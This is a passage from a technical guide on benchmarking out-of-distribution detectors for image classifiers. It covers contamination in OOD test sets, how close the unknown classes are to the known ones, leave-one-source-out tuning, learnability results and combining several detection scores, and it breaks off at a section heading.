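| ROSETTA | 81.50 | 81.37 | 81.84 | 81.87 | 81.37 |

With five times as many unknown classes, the unadapted classifier's score falls by 2.4 points and ROSETTA's barely changes. The number of classes can't itself lower a fixed detector's score, although Zhao and colleagues describe the larger sets as more challenging. The pooled score is a weighted average across classes, so a new class lowers it only if that class is harder than the average of those already there. If the digits are equally common and each set includes all the digits in the smaller sets, the first two digits average 70.8 and the last two 65.5, a wider gap than the one between the smallest and largest sets.

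The experiment adds classes but not sources, since all ten digits come from the same collection of street photographs. It can't show how well a detector works on a mix of house numbers, textures and new animals.

Results on the older splits are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues list published and new results for 14 methods. Going from CIFAR+10 to CIFAR+50 lowers AUROC by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points for 13 of them and raises it for the other. All 14 score higher on CIFAR+50, which has 50 unknown classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has four. The known classes also differ between those two tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of unknown classes, but ranking the tests by openness clearly puts them in the wrong order of difficulty.

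The share of unknown images a method rejects can vary widely even when openness stays the same. Kareinen and colleagues divided 20 classes of zooplankton images into 12 known and 8 unknown classes in five different ways, so openness was always 13.4%. Five very small classes were unknown in every split, and the other three unknown classes changed. Their best method rejected 75.9% of unknown images on average, with a standard deviation of 18.3 percentage points across the splits.

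### Choose how close the unknown classes are

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to control how close the unknown classes are to the known ones. For a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they took two sets of 1,000 other classes from a larger version of ImageNet. The Easy set is far from the known classes in meaning and the Hard set is near them, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of meanings. Both sets have an openness of 18.4%. The benchmark also includes datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, where experts have defined the classes precisely.

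Wang and colleagues tested a standard classifier on all four in 2024. They used the largest logit, with its sign reversed, as the score.

| Known classes | AUROC, Easy | AUROC, Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.751 |
| Birds | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Cars | 0.940 | 0.822 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 | 0.826 |

AUROC is 0.05 to 0.12 lower when the unknown classes are close to the known ones. Vaze and colleagues likewise concluded that the choice of split affects results much more than openness does.

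OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang et al., 2023), which tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, is weaker evidence than it seems because its near-OOD sets for ImageNet are hard by definition. In the CIFAR-10 groups, which are based on content, softmax's AUROC is only 0.027 lower on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data, a smaller drop than in any row of the SSB table.

Inputs that differ greatly from the training data can also be hard to detect. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tests detectors on synthetic images that look nothing like photographs and imitate faults such as a broken camera. Many detectors struggled with these images, especially some that did well on natural ones. A test set of only close classes would miss this weakness, so it helps to include close classes, distant classes and a few artificial inputs, with each group labelled as a separate source.

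Distance in a word hierarchy can mislead too. WordNet's "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, although most of its pictures show German shepherds, which ImageNet includes as a known class. Where possible, it helps to measure closeness in more than one way, for example by taxonomy and by how often the classifier confuses the new class with a known one. It also helps to photograph the close classes with the same camera and in the same places as the known ones, because otherwise a detector may identify the new species by its background.

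### Remove known objects from the unknown images

The "police dog" pictures are an example of contamination, where a supposed OOD image shows an object from a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the OOD sets in common use for ImageNet. Leaving out unclear cases, they found known objects in these shares of the images:

| OOD set | Images with a known object |
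|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB Easy | 53.4% |
| SSB Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination is visible from the labels alone. Places has a class called "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has one called "hay". The rest is visible only in the images. A picture labeled "striped" in Textures may show a zebra, and a photograph of a table knife may include a plate.

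Contamination especially penalises good detectors. One picture of a flying fox, an unknown class, had oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as an error. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was scored as correctly rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four datasets, the transformer's FPR95 fell on all four, and by more than half on some. It fell further for the Mahalanobis score than for softmax, so contamination had also hidden part of the difference between detectors.

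To see how much contamination can distort results, let c be the contaminated share of an OOD set, and consider an ideal detector that scores contaminated images exactly like ordinary ID images. It accepts 95% of them, so its FPR95 is at least 0.95c, or 57% on Places. It also ranks them no better than chance against ID images, so its AUROC is at most 1 − c/2, or 0.733 on SSB Easy. The classifier in the previous table reached 0.803 there. If the estimate of 53.4% contamination is right, the classifier must have rated contaminated images as more likely to be OOD than ordinary ID images at least 63% of the time, so part of its good result came from failing to recognise known objects.

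Contamination also makes the difference between SSB Easy and SSB Hard look smaller than it probably is, because Easy contains more of it. If contaminated images had an AUROC of 0.65 in both sets, the clean images would have 0.98 in Easy and 0.82 in Hard, a gap three times the published one.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid contamination. It has 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes, and their procedure works for other datasets:

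1. Compare the definition of each candidate class with every known class, and drop it if they overlap under any reasonable reading. A Sumatran orangutan fails this test because one of the names for ImageNet's class is simply "orangutan".
2. Look at every remaining image. Show the classifier's five most likely known classes beside it, since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind.
3. Delete the image if any part of a known object is visible or if the case is unclear. Also delete it if the unknown object itself is missing, as in a photograph of an animal's tracks.

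ImageNet-OOD is another, larger hand-curated set. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

It also helps to search for duplicates. De la Jara and colleagues found a photograph in the "igloo" class of Places that is also in ImageNet's validation set, which supplies the ID test images. The two files differ only in how they were compressed. No detector can be right about both, since it would have to accept one copy and reject the other.

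Such pairs can be found by computing features for all images with a pretrained network and inspecting the closest matches between the ID and OOD sets. Similarity is not reliable enough to delete images automatically. When De la Jara and colleagues set a similarity threshold that 95% of ID images passed, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in four older OOD sets passed it too.

They chose OpenOOD v1.5 for their own tests partly to avoid such problems. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out Places but keeps SSB Hard and Textures, so contamination still affects its results.

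### Set the proportions

A test set has two kinds of proportion: the ratio of OOD to ID inputs, and each source's share of the OOD inputs. When Zhao and colleagues varied the OOD-to-ID ratio from 0.2 to 1 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the unadapted classifier's OSCR stayed between 39.87 and 40.03.

Adaptive methods need to be tested at several ratios. In the same experiment, TENT, which adapts by making the classifier's predictions more confident, dropped from an OSCR of 47.68 at the lowest ratio to 42.16 at the highest. ROSETTA's OSCR stayed between 56.63 and 57.51.

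One of the ratios should be zero, meaning no unknown images. At that ratio, UniEnt+, an adaptive method that makes predictions less confident on inputs that seem unknown, labelled only 39.96% of corrupted ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 45.93% for TENT alone and 46.99% for ROSETTA. A system that sees unfamiliar inputs only occasionally would lose that accuracy most of the time.

The pooled result depends on each source's share of the test set, even when the detector stays the same. Collecting about the same number of images from each source makes the per-source results about equally precise, and the pooled result can then use realistic weights. If a detector accepts 20% of a source, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 images and 2 with 400. NINCO averages 92 images per class, which is enough to identify a class that a detector mostly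 misses but not to rank classes with similar results.

Weighting afterwards doesn't work for precision or for adaptive detectors, which need a test set that really has the expected mix.

### Draw enough splits

Five splits are customary but can leave a lot of uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 18.3 percentage points, the mean of five independent splits has a standard error of 8.2 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 37 splits. These figures are only a rough guide, because the zooplankton splits shared most of their classes and so weren't fully independent.

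The best zooplankton method, which was trained to gather each known class around a fixed point, rejected 75.9% of unknown images, while ArcFace, a technique from face recognition, rejected 72.4%. This 3.5-point difference is small compared with that uncertainty. Comparing detectors within each split helps, because hard unknown classes usually lower both results, so the difference varies less than either one.

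Using more unknown classes per split also helps, because a single odd class then has less influence. Kareinen and colleagues had ten unknown classes in each split of their phytoplankton data, and the standard deviation was 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 20 for zooplankton. This difference is in the expected direction, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

If the classifier is fixed, you can redraw only the unknown classes from a larger collection. The classifier needs retraining only when the split removes classes from its training data. In either case, settings should be chosen using unknown classes that are not in the test set.

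### Report the worst source as well as the mean

In the plankton experiments, overall accuracy for the best zooplankton method varied by only 0.8 percentage points across splits, while its rejection rate for unknown images varied by 18.3 points. Overall accuracy hid this variation because most of the test images were known. Averaging results over sources can similarly hide a failure on one of them.

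De la Jara and colleagues give a large example. They ran seven CLIP-based detectors on 17 "domains", including photographs of birds and food, satellite images and line drawings. These domains are ID datasets, not OOD sources, so the study shows what happens when the known classes change. They left one dataset out of the summary because its own textures also appeared among the OOD images. Over the other 16, two detectors stood out:

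| Detector | Mean FPR95 | Worst FPR95 | Datasets above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 96% | 5 |
| NegLabel | 36.5% | 89% | 2 |

NegLabel compares an image with the names of the known classes and with thousands of other words from WordNet. It has the best worst case, while Mahalanobis has the best mean. Mahalanobis did worst on ImageNet and NegLabel did worst on CIFAR-100, so neither could be trusted on a new dataset without testing. In practice, an FPR95 of 89% is hardly better than one of 96%. Counting the datasets on which each detector accepted more than half of the OOD images is a more useful way to compare them.

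Some of these failures may be partly artificial, because the OOD images for most domains came from a shared pool, and De la Jara and colleagues didn't remove images that showed a class known in that domain. Comparing the mean with the worst case is just as useful across OOD sources, where the known classes stay the same.

The template below shows how to report a test with several sources. It uses invented figures for the wildlife census's 200-species classifier, with 400 images per source and five draws of the unknown images.

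| Source or summary | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR95, lowest to highest draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species, close relatives | 0.78 | 62% | 55–70% |
| New species, distant relatives | 0.88 | 41% | 33–50% |
| Generated animals | 0.84 | 50% | 46–54% |
| Bark and cloth | 0.98 | 7% | 5–10% |
| Mean over sources | 0.87 | 40% | 36–44% |
| Worst source (close relatives) | 0.78 | 62% | 55–70% |
| Pooled, in proportions 10 : 20 : 10 : 60 | 0.93 | 24% | 21–27% |

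The pooled row estimates how well detection would work in the census if bark and cloth made up 60% of the unfamiliar images. The result would be much worse in a season with many new species, and a reader can recalculate it from the first four rows. The text above the table should state the number of known and unknown classes, the classifier's accuracy on the known ones, the rule for calling a species "close", the definition of FPR95, and who checked the images for known objects.

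When a test set has many small sources, chance can make the worst one look worse than it is. Suppose a detector's true acceptance rate is 20% for every class in a set like NINCO, with 64 classes of 92 images each. The worst class would still show a rate of about 30% by chance. It helps to report the number of images beside each result, and to confirm the worst source on fresh images before redesigning the detector around it.

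## Tune the detector without seeing the source it will be tested on

Suppose the developers of the wildlife census want to detect more close relatives of the known species. They could collect 800 photographs of such relatives, fit the detector on 400 and test it on the other 400. This is the usual check for a fitted detector. It reveals one fault, memorisation, because a detector that has memorised the first 400 photographs will do badly on the rest.

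Testing on the second half can't reveal that a detector has learned where the photographs came from. If all 800 came from one reserve whose cameras add a yellow tint, a rule that rejects yellowish pictures works as well on the second half as on the first, but it would miss close relatives photographed elsewhere. Testing on more pictures from that reserve would only give a more precise estimate of the detector's accuracy there.

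Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets to expose this fault. The detector learns to separate the ID data from one OOD dataset and is tested on another. They ran every combination of their datasets and found that the usual two-dataset test gave optimistic results.

The same problem arises in domain generalisation, the study of models trained in several settings, or domains, for use in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, use the term "oracle selection" for choosing a model's settings on data from the test domain. They ask researchers to label such results clearly and not to compare them with results from models tuned without that data.

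Papers on OOD detection still differ in how they tune detectors. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for each type of image artefact, such as ink marks of a given colour, using the best setting for that type. This is a reasonable way to estimate how detectable each artefact could be, but no single detector achieves all those results. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) is stricter and uses different classes for OOD validation and OOD testing. That rules out tuning on the test classes, but the two sets of classes can still come from the same source and share its cameras or file compression.

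### How much of the gain carries over

Lee and Kang measured how much a detector gains from having seen the source it is tested on. They split the ID data into halves A and B, and each OOD source t into halves t₁ and t₂. They then fitted the same kind of detector in two ways and tested both on the same inputs:

within: w(t) = AUROC on B and t₂ after fitting on A and t₁

hold-out: h(t) = AUROC on B and t₂ after fitting on A and the first halves of all sources except t

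The inflation is the average difference over the m sources:

I = (1/m) · Σₜ [w(t) − h(t)]

A shortage of examples can't explain much of this difference. Judging by the dataset sizes, the hold-out fit has more OOD images than the within fit for every source except SSB Hard, the largest of the ImageNet sources.

They ran the comparison on 11 public ImageNet networks with five OOD sources, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures with six sources, training each architecture three times. As a baseline they needed a score with nothing to tune. They scaled each feature vector to length one, computed its squared Mahalanobis distance d_c to the mean of every known class c, and used

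score = log(min_c d_c) − log(Var_c d_c)

The score min_c d_c − α · Var_c d_c has one constant, α, and is high when an input is far from its nearest class and about equally far from all the others. Larger fits use either the whole feature vector or 13 summary numbers, such as the nearest distance, the energy and the gap between the top two logits. The linear fits penalize large weights. AUROC is in percent in this table and the rest of the section.

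| What the developer fits | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear, 13 summaries | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network, 13 summaries | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear, full features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
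| Neural network, full features | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

Under the usual check, the linear fit on full features gains 9.78 points over the baseline on ImageNet, but it gains only 2.52 on an unseen source. On CIFAR-100, it gains 13.67 points under the same check but loses 6.14 on an unseen source. A developer who trusted that check on CIFAR-100 would replace a score that takes no extra work with a worse one.

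The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear fit's FPR95 is 4.98% on sources it was fitted to and 35.32% on unseen ones. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.20% to 79.84%, above the baseline's 72.72%.

Lee and Kang conclude that every fit larger than a single constant fails. That is true of the within figures, but it underrates the detectors. The linear fit on full features has the best hold-out AUROC in the ImageNet columns and beats the baseline on all 11 networks. Fitting can be worthwhile, but only the hold-out result can show whether it is.

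The contamination figures from Bitterwolf and colleagues also suggest that the within fit recognises which dataset an image comes from. The linear fit averages 98.91 over five ImageNet sources, so its AUROC on SSB Hard must be at least 94.55, even if it scores 100 on the other four. An estimated 41.6% of SSB Hard images show a known object. To reach 94.55, the fit must score these contaminated images above ordinary ImageNet images at least 87% of the time, even if it ranks every clean image perfectly. Because the contaminated images show known objects, the fit can't be separating them by detecting unfamiliar objects alone.

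### One constant is safe to tune

The one-constant row in the table uses an α tuned on the same source it is tested on. Most papers choose constants on a validation dataset that the benchmark designates, which gives their methods less of an advantage. When Lee and Kang did this, the inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

As they point out, the designated datasets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100, are also among the test sources, so one result in each average isn't a true hold-out. This flaw probably matters little because the inflation is so close to zero. The tuned constant scores only 0.27 points above the baseline on ImageNet, and it scores 0.10 below it on CIFAR-100.

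A single constant can adapt only slightly to one source, and even less when it is tuned on several at once. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found a similar effect in domain generalization, where choosing settings on the test data raised accuracy less as the number of test domains grew.

Another option is to tune on simulated OOD data, which avoids favouring any real source. Gaussian noise is a common choice, but *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that earlier work gave no way to choose the simulation's settings, and proposes one. Lee and Kang tested its approach, which retrains the classifier on subsets of the known classes and treats the remaining classes as OOD. On CIFAR-100, it performed worse than the score that requires no fitting, and the chosen constant varied tenfold depending on which classes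 they left out.

### Why the fit learns the source

Model size isn't the main cause of overfitting here. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summaries as input and increased the number of parameters from 13 to 540,000, inflation rose by only 1.61 points and hold-out AUROC fell by 0.34.

It matters more whether the input reveals which known class an image resembles. To test this, they gave a linear fit the distances from an image to all the class means, either unsorted or sorted. The unsorted list keeps the classes in a fixed order, so the fit can learn that images from one source tend to be close to "fox". The sorted list puts the same distances in order from smallest to largest, so the fit can no longer tell which class each belongs to.

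| Input to the linear fit | ImageNet, hold-out | ImageNet, inflation | CIFAR-100, hold-out | CIFAR-100, inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 88.94 | 3.11 | 80.02 | 6.83 |
| Unsorted distances | 90.11 | 8.33 | 76.12 | 16.83 |

The unsorted fit had more inflation on all 17 networks. In the hold-out results, unsorted distances did better on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-100, but the ImageNet result reversed when Lee and Kang fixed the penalty on large weights instead of choosing it from the data. Class identity can therefore help detect new sources, but it made the usual check more misleading on every network.

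In one comparison for CIFAR-100, one fit used four random combinations of the sorted distances and another used the full unsorted list. Their hold-out AUROCs on unseen sources were nearly equal, at 76.10 and 76.12. Under the usual check, they would have been 80.24 and 92.95.

The earlier formula for the loss on a new source, ‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ), explains both results, where ‖Δ‖ is the source's distance from the ID data and θ is its angle to the learned direction. With 13 summaries, the average distance was 1.61 and the average cosine 0.891. With 13 random directions in feature space, which do reveal class identity, they were 0.55 and 0.403. Putting these averages into the formula gives a loss of about 0.18 d′ for the summaries and 0.33 d′ for the random directions. The measured losses were 0.17 and 0.41. The summaries separate the new source better, and they still lose less because the sources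 lie in similar directions.

Using all the feature directions increases the length to 3.55 but raises the cosine only to 0.49, so the predicted loss is about 1.8, compared with a measured loss of 1.44. The formula ranks fits by their inflation better than it predicts the exact amount of inflation, and it applies only approximately to neural networks.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same lack of transfer in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They computed the Mahalanobis score from only the feature directions that best suited one OOD dataset, which raised AUROC on that dataset by more than 10 points on average. But for one vision transformer, the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on Textures and on iNaturalist plants.

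### More sources help, up to a point

If fitting on one source gives the detector the wrong direction, fitting on several might average out to a better one. Lee and Kang varied the number of sources used to fit the detector and measured inflation on a source left out of the fit, averaging over every possible choice of sources.

| Other sources in the fit | ImageNet, sorted | ImageNet, unsorted | CIFAR-100, sorted | CIFAR-100, unsorted |
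|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.78 | 13.65 | 10.45 | 25.93 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 10.55 | 8.48 | 22.39 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 9.10 | 7.58 | 20.02 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 8.33 | 7.12 | 18.36 |
| 5 | – | – | 6.83 | 16.83 |

Inflation falls with every added source and is still falling at the largest number available, so we can't tell from these benchmarks where it would stop. On ImageNet, most of the drop comes from adding the second and third sources.

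Fitting beat not fitting in only one of the four columns, and there it took three sources. In that column, which used unsorted distances on ImageNet, hold-out AUROC was 84.80 with one source and 89.34 with three, compared with a baseline of 89.13. A developer with only one or two OOD sources should probably use a score that needs no fitting, or tune a single constant.

### What no amount of training data can guarantee

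In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that a good detector cannot, in general, be learned from ID data alone, however much there is. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only ID examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions that might occur.

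Their first limit applies when ID and OOD data overlap. In the earlier example, foxes, deer and owls each make up a third of the ID photographs, and an unseen species has the same features as foxes. If a share α of all inputs comes from the unseen species, accepting fox-like inputs gives an error rate of α, while rejecting them gives (1 − α)/3. Accepting is better when α is below one quarter, and rejecting is better when it is above. Photographs of the known animals contain no information about α, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases.

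The theorem assumes that the OOD share can take any value, that the distributions overlap, and that the available rules can bring the error on ID data and the error on OOD data to zero separately. In the example, accepting everything brings the ID error to zero, and rejecting everything brings the OOD error to zero.

Detection can be unlearnable even without any overlap. A finite set of ID photographs leaves gaps, and the images in a gap may be ID or come from a new source. The proof requires that every input is rejected by at least one available rule, that there is no finite limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and that the rules have finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit on the size of a set of inputs they can label in every possible way. Typical neural networks have finite VC dimension. In 2024, Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for AUROC.

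These statements concern a guarantee covering every possible case, and detection becomes learnable under narrower assumptions. Fang and colleagues showed that, if the inputs are bounded and only a finite number of ID distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly optimal for both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it. For mixed unknowns, this means the sources must not require conflicting rules. Detection is also learnable, and the nearest-neighbour score is enough, when every OOD source lies at least a fixed distance from the ID data, the set of rules is suitable, the input space is closed and bounded, and the known classes are themselves learnable.

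Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied when detection can be learned if the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution and the rules are unrestricted. They found that a lack of overlap between the ID and OOD data still wasn't enough, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection was learnable when the ID and OOD data were separated by a fixed distance, or when they didn't overlap and at least one had a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest practical detectors may work because real data have properties like these.

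Nobody can check such an assumption for a source that hasn't appeared yet. Examples from other sources help only if the new source resembles them in some useful way. The theorems don't establish how likely that is, but leaving out known sources one at a time gives an estimate.

### Leave one source out

The procedure below adapts the leave-one-domain-out method that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe. It adds a second loop for choosing settings, so that the left-out source doesn't influence them.

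1. Group the OOD data by origin. Put two folders in the same source if a detector could recognise both by the same accident, such as a shared camera, website or image generator. For network attacks, a source would be a whole attack family. Any auxiliary OOD images used to train the classifier count as seen.

2. Split the ID data and every source into a fitting half and a test half. List the detectors and settings to compare, including at least one score that fits nothing.

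3. Set one source aside. For each setting, leave out each remaining source in turn, fit on the others, and average the results. Take the best setting and fit it again on all the remaining sources.

4. Test this detector on the source set aside in step 3, using the ID test half and a threshold set from ID data. Test the score that fits nothing on the same inputs. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other source.

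5. Fit the detector once more with the tested source included, using only its fitting half, and subtract the hold-out AUROC from the new one. This gives the inflation for that source.

6. Keep the fitted detector only if its hold-out results beat the unfitted score on average and are no worse on the hardest source. Choose its settings again by leaving out each source in turn, fit it on all of them, and report the hold-out figures from step 4.

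With five sources and 20 settings, the hold-out results require 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 small fits plus five final ones, and choosing the settings for deployment requires another 101 fits. This usually takes little compute for a post-hoc detector, because the classifier processes each image only once. Lee and Kang stored the features of every network and reused them for all later fits.

Sources need equal weight in the fit as well as in the average. If the developer pools the images without weighting them, the largest dataset mostly determines the direction the detector learns.

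The average hold-out result predicts performance on a new source only if that source resembles a draw from the same population as the collected ones. For example, an average over five sets of natural photographs is little help in predicting how well a detector will flag images from a broken camera. The average also overestimates performance if the developer compares many detectors and keeps the best one, so it helps to reserve one source for a single final test.

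### Signs that a gain won't carry over

Readers often have only a paper's reported gain and can't run the procedure. They can first check whether the authors fitted or tuned anything on the sources they tested. Separate settings for each OOD dataset are a clear warning sign, as is a validation set drawn from the same collection as the test set. A fit on raw features or on distances to named classes deserves more suspicion than one on sorted distances or a few summaries.

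Near-perfect results on a contaminated dataset are another warning, because a detector that responds only to unfamiliar objects couldn't achieve them.

Someone with access to the features can also measure the angles by computing each source's mean displacement from the ID data and comparing it with the average displacement of the other sources. They can then apply the formula for the loss without refitting the detector. For a linear fit, a long displacement at a wide angle predicts high inflation.

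Another useful check is to remove one source from the tuning data and choose the settings again. If the best constant changes tenfold, it depends on the particular sources used and will probably be wrong for others.

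## Combine scores that catch different kinds of unfamiliar input

Tuning can't make a score respond to something it doesn't measure. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built the BROAD benchmark to find out how detectors perform on kinds of input they weren't designed for. ImageNet is the ID data, and twelve datasets cover five kinds of shift:

- New classes, from ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O and the iNaturalist collection of plants and animals.
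- Adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes calculated to mislead a classifier. Two attack methods produced them.
- Synthetic images of ImageNet's own classes, from the generators BigGAN and Stable Diffusion.
- Corruptions of ImageNet photographs by blur, noise, snow or extra brightness, all at full strength.
- Several labels, meaning 2,000 photographs in which at least two known classes each fill much of the picture.

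Only the first kind contains unknown classes. In BROAD, a corrupted photograph counts as OOD even if the classifier labels it correctly. That rule would be wrong for a system that has to tolerate bad weather.

The table shows results for a vision transformer. AUROC is in percent throughout this section. DICE is an energy score computed with only the classifier's most important weights.

| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several labels |
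|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.56 | 58.45 | 64.78 | 78.62 | 71.93 |
| Energy | 95.52 | 59.72 | 65.91 | 83.83 | 71.27 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.38 | 74.75 | 68.98 | 83.29 | 63.41 |
| Mahalanobis, average of all layers | 89.17 | 85.64 | 72.45 | 95.55 | 26.06 |
| DICE | 55.70 | 78.29 | 77.84 | 86.67 | 61.23 |

Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers is the best score for detecting corruptions, but it does far worse than chance on photographs with several labels (AUROC 26.06). It usually places a picture of two known objects closer to the training data than an ordinary picture of one. The second object seems to cause this, because AUROC was 46.66 on similar photographs that contained only one of the known classes. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on photographs with several labels to 73.94 but lower it on corruptions to 4.45.

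A score can also fail on one source within a kind of unfamiliar input. On a ResNet-50, the energy score had an AUROC of 18.52 for one attack aimed at that network, while the Mahalanobis distance over all layers had 86.00.

### Fit a distribution to several scores at once

Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined scores without using any OOD examples to fit the combination:

1. Compute many scores for ID images that the classifier wasn't trained on. They used 45,000.
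2. Find scores that are highly correlated on these images. From each such group, keep the score that best separates correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. This left eight scores for each network.
3. Discard the misclassified images, because their scores can be atypical even though they are ID.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the remaining images. Each image is now a point s with one coordinate per score, and the mixture describes where such points usually lie.
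5. Give a new image a high combined score if its point is unlikely:

p(s) = Σᵢ πᵢ · N(s; μᵢ, Cᵢ),  score = −log p(s)

Each of the ten components has a weight πᵢ, a mean μᵢ and a covariance matrix Cᵢ. The number of components was chosen by testing how well the mixture detected misclassified ID images. The exact number has little effect on detection. On the ResNet-50, average AUROC was 71.85 with one component, 73.46 with ten and 71.44 with twenty.

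The covariance matrices let the mixture catch an input whose scores are each ordinary but form an unusual combination. Suppose the softmax and energy scores are jointly normal on ID photographs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. A new photograph scores −1.5 on softmax and +1.5 on energy, so the classifier gives one species a much higher probability than the others although its overall response is weak. On either score, about 13% of ID photographs are at least this far from the mean. But the two scores usually rise and fall together, so only about one ID photograph in 77,000 has a pair of values at least this unlikely. For a photograph that scores +1.5 on both, the figure is 29%.

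A mixture flags unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. This probably helps detect photographs of several objects, which have unusually small all-layer distances.

The rule in step 2 can discard a useful score. The researchers dropped two scores because they were close to chance at detecting misclassified ID images. On the transformer, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance did barely better (54.93), but it was the best single score for both corruptions and attacks. A developer who applied the rule strictly would have dropped it. It is safer to drop a score because it correlates with another than because it is weak at detecting errors.

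### The gain is mostly in consistency

The next table compares the ensemble for each network with the best single score for each kind of shift. The "best single" figures in the last row use one score for all five kinds, so they aren't averages of the figures above them.

| Kind of shift | Transformer, best single | Transformer, ensemble | ResNet-50, best single | ResNet-50, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
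| New classes | 97.38 | 94.97 | 81.55 | 80.42 |
| Adversarial | 85.64 | 82.67 | 71.49 | 75.21 |
| Synthetic | 77.84 | 78.45 | 65.57 | 62.38 |
| Corruptions | 95.55 | 92.76 | 91.38 | 90.56 |
| Several labels | 72.49 | 73.27 | 67.52 | 60.79 |
| Average over all five | 77.56 | 84.42 | 71.93 | 73.87 |

The ensemble beats the best specialist in only three of the ten comparisons. On the transformer, its advantage is that it doesn't do very badly on any kind of shift. Its lowest result is 73.27, while each score used alone falls to 65.17 or lower on at least one kind.

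On the ResNet-50, the ensemble gains 1.94 points on average. The paper's text reports a gain of 4.04, but that is relative to a score called ReAct, and another score in the same table, SHE, does better than ReAct. SHE compares an image's features with the average pattern for its predicted class. Its worst result is 60.91, slightly above the ensemble's 60.79, so the ensemble doesn't improve the worst case here.

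An average over one kind of input can also hide a failure on a single source. On the ResNet-50, the ensemble's 62.38 for synthetic images averages 77.02 on Stable Diffusion and 47.73 on BigGAN, which is slightly worse than guessing. One of its eight components, a gradient-based score called GradNorm, reached 75.65 on BigGAN alone. An ensemble can therefore miss a source that one of its scores detects, because the other scores can outweigh it.

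The full ensembles take 10 to 14 times as long as running the classifier once. Three of the scores account for most of this time because they need gradients or extra passes through the network. A fast version uses softmax probability, the largest logit, energy and two Mahalanobis distances, and adds 25% to the running time on the transformer and 19% on the ResNet-50. It averages 82.65 on the transformer, which keeps most of the gain. On the ResNet-50 it averages 72.27, only 0.34 points above SHE, which needs almost no extra computation.

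### No rule for combining scores suits every source

The best way to combine scores depends on how an unseen source will affect them, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose two scores are independent on ID data and each follows N(0,1). A developer could combine them in four ways:

- Add them.
- Test each one separately, and reject an input if either score is in the top 2.5% of ID values or both are in the top 5%.
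- Fit a joint density, and reject inputs with a low likelihood.
- Use the joint rank, which is the share of ID inputs that score no higher on either measure, and reject inputs for which it is large.

The table shows the share of OOD inputs each rule detects when it wrongly rejects 5% of ID inputs.

| Change in the two scores' means | Sum | Separate tests | Joint density | Joint rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
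| +3 and −3 | 5% | 85% | 97% | 0% |
| +3 and 0 | 68% | 86% | 77% | 29% |
| +1.5 and +1.5 | 68% | 56% | 46% | 64% |

Adding the scores works well when both rise a little, but it fails completely when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. Separate tests are best when only one score responds. Using the joint density is best when the scores move in opposite directions, but it also means checking for low values, which doesn't help when both scores rise.

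### Separate tests need only ID data

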